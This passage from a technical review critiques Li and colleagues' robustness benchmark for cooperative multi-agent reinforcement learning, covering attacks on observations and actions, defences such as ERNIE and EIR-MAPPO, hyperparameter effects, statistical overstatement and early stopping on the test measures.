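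Results for actual defences are more mixed. WALL trains only on hostile actions, yet in the IBAL tests it won 89% of its games against gradient attacks on observations, compared with 74% for undefended QMIX. Li and colleagues say EIR-MAPPO, a method that infers which agents are compromised, resists hostile actions but is still vulnerable to false observations. The EIR-MAPPO paper, which has the same first author, reported that the method also resisted false observations.

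Transfer from actions to observations makes some sense, since a team that has learned to cope with a misbehaving member may be able to do so whatever the cause. The reverse is less likely, because an agent that learns to ignore small errors in its own sensors gets no practice with a bad teammate. A full answer would require training teams against each of the 13 disturbances in turn and testing them on all of them.

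### MADDPG for actions, MAPPO for observations

The three algorithms were about equally robust overall, but MADDPG did better when actions were disturbed, and MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations were. Li and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the result on actions. MADDPG adds noise to its agents' actions throughout training, so they keep learning from slightly altered actions, whereas MAPPO and HAPPO policies become more deterministic as training converges.

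The study attributes MAPPO and HAPPO's advantage under perturbed observations to their centralised critic. That can't be the reason, because MADDPG also has one. The advantage may not be general either, since MADDPG scored better than MAPPO in Han and colleagues' landmark task under both random noise and learned attacks on observations.

### Which settings helped

To compare settings across tasks, Li and colleagues express each change as

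$$\frac{R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

If an untrained team scores −100, the default team −50 and the new one −30, the change is 40%. The percentage is relative to the default team's improvement over the untrained team, so it can become very large when that improvement is small. If an attack lowered the default team's score to −95, the same gain of 20 points would count as 400%. This may be why a single change of setting altered robustness by up to 1,123% in one task, but cooperation by no more than 190%. The averages limit such extreme values.

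In nine of the 18 tasks, the choice of hyperparameters had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm. These were the clearest results:

| Change | Effect when made alone | Weight in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Critic learns faster than the actor | Better, $t(161)=10.02$ | 0.78 |
| Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU | Better, $t(161)=6.31$ | −0.24 |
| GAE off | Better, $t(107)=7.44$ | −0.57 |
| PopArt off | Better, $t(107)=4.84$ | 2.05 |
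| Agents share one network | Worse, $t(161)=7.01$ | 0.89 |

ReLU is a common network component that outputs zero for every negative input, while Leaky ReLU lets a small signal through. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) is the method that $\lambda_{GAE}$ adjusted in the Hanabi experiments. PopArt rescales the values the critic has to predict.

The last column comes from a regression on the best combination of settings for each task. A positive weight means a setting's separate effect carried over to the combination. The weights for Leaky ReLU and turning GAE off are negative, although Li and colleagues recommend both. The faster critic is the best supported change in the table because it helped both alone and in combination.

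The $t$ statistics overstate the certainty of the results. Most of them are based on 162 pairs, the product of 18 tasks, three algorithms and three measures, so the tests seem to treat the cooperation, robustness and resilience of the same teams as independent evidence. The test of parameter sharing also uses 162 pairs, although HAPPO doesn't support sharing and should have contributed none.

Several effects depend on the task. Sharing one network helped in Traffic, where the agents have similar jobs, and in StarCraft, where MAPPO's reward on the map 3m was 18.62 with sharing and 11.58 without it. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the reward rose from 12,256 to 17,261 when the agents stopped sharing. Turning GAE off made little difference in StarCraft but lowered Ant's reward to 8,253. The recommendations are therefore better treated as settings to try than as rules.

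### The entropy coefficient

A larger entropy bonus improved cooperation, robustness and resilience for MAPPO and HAPPO ($t(107)=6.64$, $p<0.001$). Li and colleagues connect this to Eysenbach and Levine's theorem about changed rewards and dynamics. But that theorem concerns a single agent whose policy stays random, and Li and colleagues say their policies become fairly deterministic. The bonus may have helped mostly by making the agents explore more states during training, as Li and colleagues also suggest.

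In combination with other settings, the highest coefficient tested, 0.1, had a positive weight for robustness (1.23) and a negative one for cooperation (−1.10). A designer who tuned only for reward without disturbances might therefore reject a coefficient that makes the team more robust.

The coefficient also affects play with unfamiliar partners, as the Hanabi results showed. Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play in Overcooked could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, whereas the earlier Overcooked papers they knew of had used between 0.005 and 0.1. They recommend trying a much wider range and measuring cross-play as well as self-play. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) included ordinary self-play baselines with coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05, and the higher value gave significantly better cross-play in Hanabi with three or four colours.

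Not every comparison includes such a baseline. The Hanabi experiments in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) pair ten agents from a new method with ten IPPO agents and use an entropy coefficient of 0.001, a fiftieth of the value that worked well in full Hanabi. The best coefficient may be different here because the game is smaller, with three colours and three ranks. But without a wider search, it is hard to tell how much a better coefficient would reduce any advantage over IPPO.

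### Comparing a new defence with an untuned baseline

Li and colleagues then chose the best combination of settings for each task. Compared with the defaults, these settings raised cooperation by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%, without any defence. A paper that tunes its new method but leaves the baseline at its defaults could therefore report a large gain in robustness even if the method had no effect.

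These averages are somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures and tasks they used to report the gains, so some settings will have looked best by luck.

The study also applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, a method that penalises sharp reactions to small changes in observation. Cooperation rose by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. This is a useful check because the study had selected the settings on teams without ERNIE.

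However, these figures compare tuned ERNIE with untuned ERNIE. A designer needs to know how tuned ERNIE compares with the tuned backbone, and the published averages are consistent with either one scoring higher. Suppose an untrained team scores 0 under a disturbance and the default backbone scores 100, which tuning raises to 134.8. If ERNIE scores 80 with default settings, its gain of 65.83% takes it to 132.7, slightly below the tuned backbone. If it scores 110, the same percentage gain takes it to 182.4.

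The same doubt applies to many of the defences described earlier. ERNIE beat its baseline in the traffic experiments even when nothing was disturbed, but better learning settings would also produce that result. Lee and colleagues were even-handed with the QMIX settings, though not with IBAL's own. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of tuning runs, use the same rule to choose among those runs, and test the winners on disturbances that were not used to choose them.

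### Early stopping on the test itself

Li and colleagues recommend early stopping in every task. Their program regularly measures cooperation, robustness and resilience during training and saves the version of the team with the highest sum of the three, whereas designers ordinarily stop training when performance on separate data no longer improves. The study compares the saved version with the one at the end of training.

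Early stopping raised robustness by 13.62% on average, cooperation by 2.85% and resilience by 2.48%. Some improvement is guaranteed because, as Li and colleagues point out, the version it selects can't have a lower total score than the final one if the final one is among the candidates. Even if ten saved versions were equally good and their measured scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

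Some of the gain may come from real changes during training, since Li and colleagues found that robustness kept changing after cooperation levelled off. A designer who saves only the last version could miss a better one. To measure the benefit of choosing among versions, Li and colleagues would have had to choose one using one set of games and report its score in another.

The rule also requires the designer to know the disturbances in advance. If robustness transfers as poorly as the study claims, a version chosen for its resistance to noisy sensors may be no better than the final version when a teammate fails. Choosing a version using some disturbances and testing it on the others would have measured the value of early stopping and how well robustness transfers in one experiment.

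### Limits of the study and other benchmarks

All three algorithms are policy-gradient methods, a limit that Li and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to the continuous actions that many of the tasks require. The results may not apply to QMIX, which most of the StarCraft defences build on. Li and colleagues also tested only one defence, ERNIE, so their results don't show whether tuning would help MIR3, or methods that train against attackers, as much.

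The default networks have no memory, which limits how well a team can adapt while a disturbance lasts. Li and colleagues also tried recurrent networks, which have memory, and found no consistent advantage.

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) covers a wider range of problems, with over 60 tasks in robotics, safe reinforcement learning and multi-agent systems. It can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the dynamics of the environment, and its experiments include MAPPO and IPPO. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* had earlier argued for testing more than one kind of disturbance and presented the MARLSafe framework.

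Li and colleagues applied their disturbances one at a time, but a real robot may have a noisy camera and a worn motor at once. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, allows any combination of disturbances to observations, actions and rewards, and of changes to gravity, friction between fingertips and keys, and the starting position of the hands. The designer sets the size and frequency of each disturbance separately. Researchers can therefore test whether a team that withstands each of two disturbances alone also withstands them together.

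The greedy observation attacks in Li and colleagues' study assume access to the agents' networks. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests attackers with less access in 22 environments. Some can read the agents' observations and others have no access at all, but the attacks were still effective. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponents instead, replacing SMAC's fixed scripted enemy with learned opponents.

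The 82,620 experiments also include no unfamiliar partners. Wolski and colleagues found that differences in training settings hardly affected cross-play in Yokai, which seems to conflict with the large effects here. But they left out the versions with poor self-play, whereas Li and colleagues kept weak settings in their analysis. Settings may strongly affect whether a team learns its task at all, but matter much less among the teams that do.

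Nobody knows yet whether the settings that help against noise and attacks also help with new partners. Li and colleagues trained five teams with different seeds for each setting, so they could find out without more training by swapping agents between those teams and repeating the tests with and without the disturbances.
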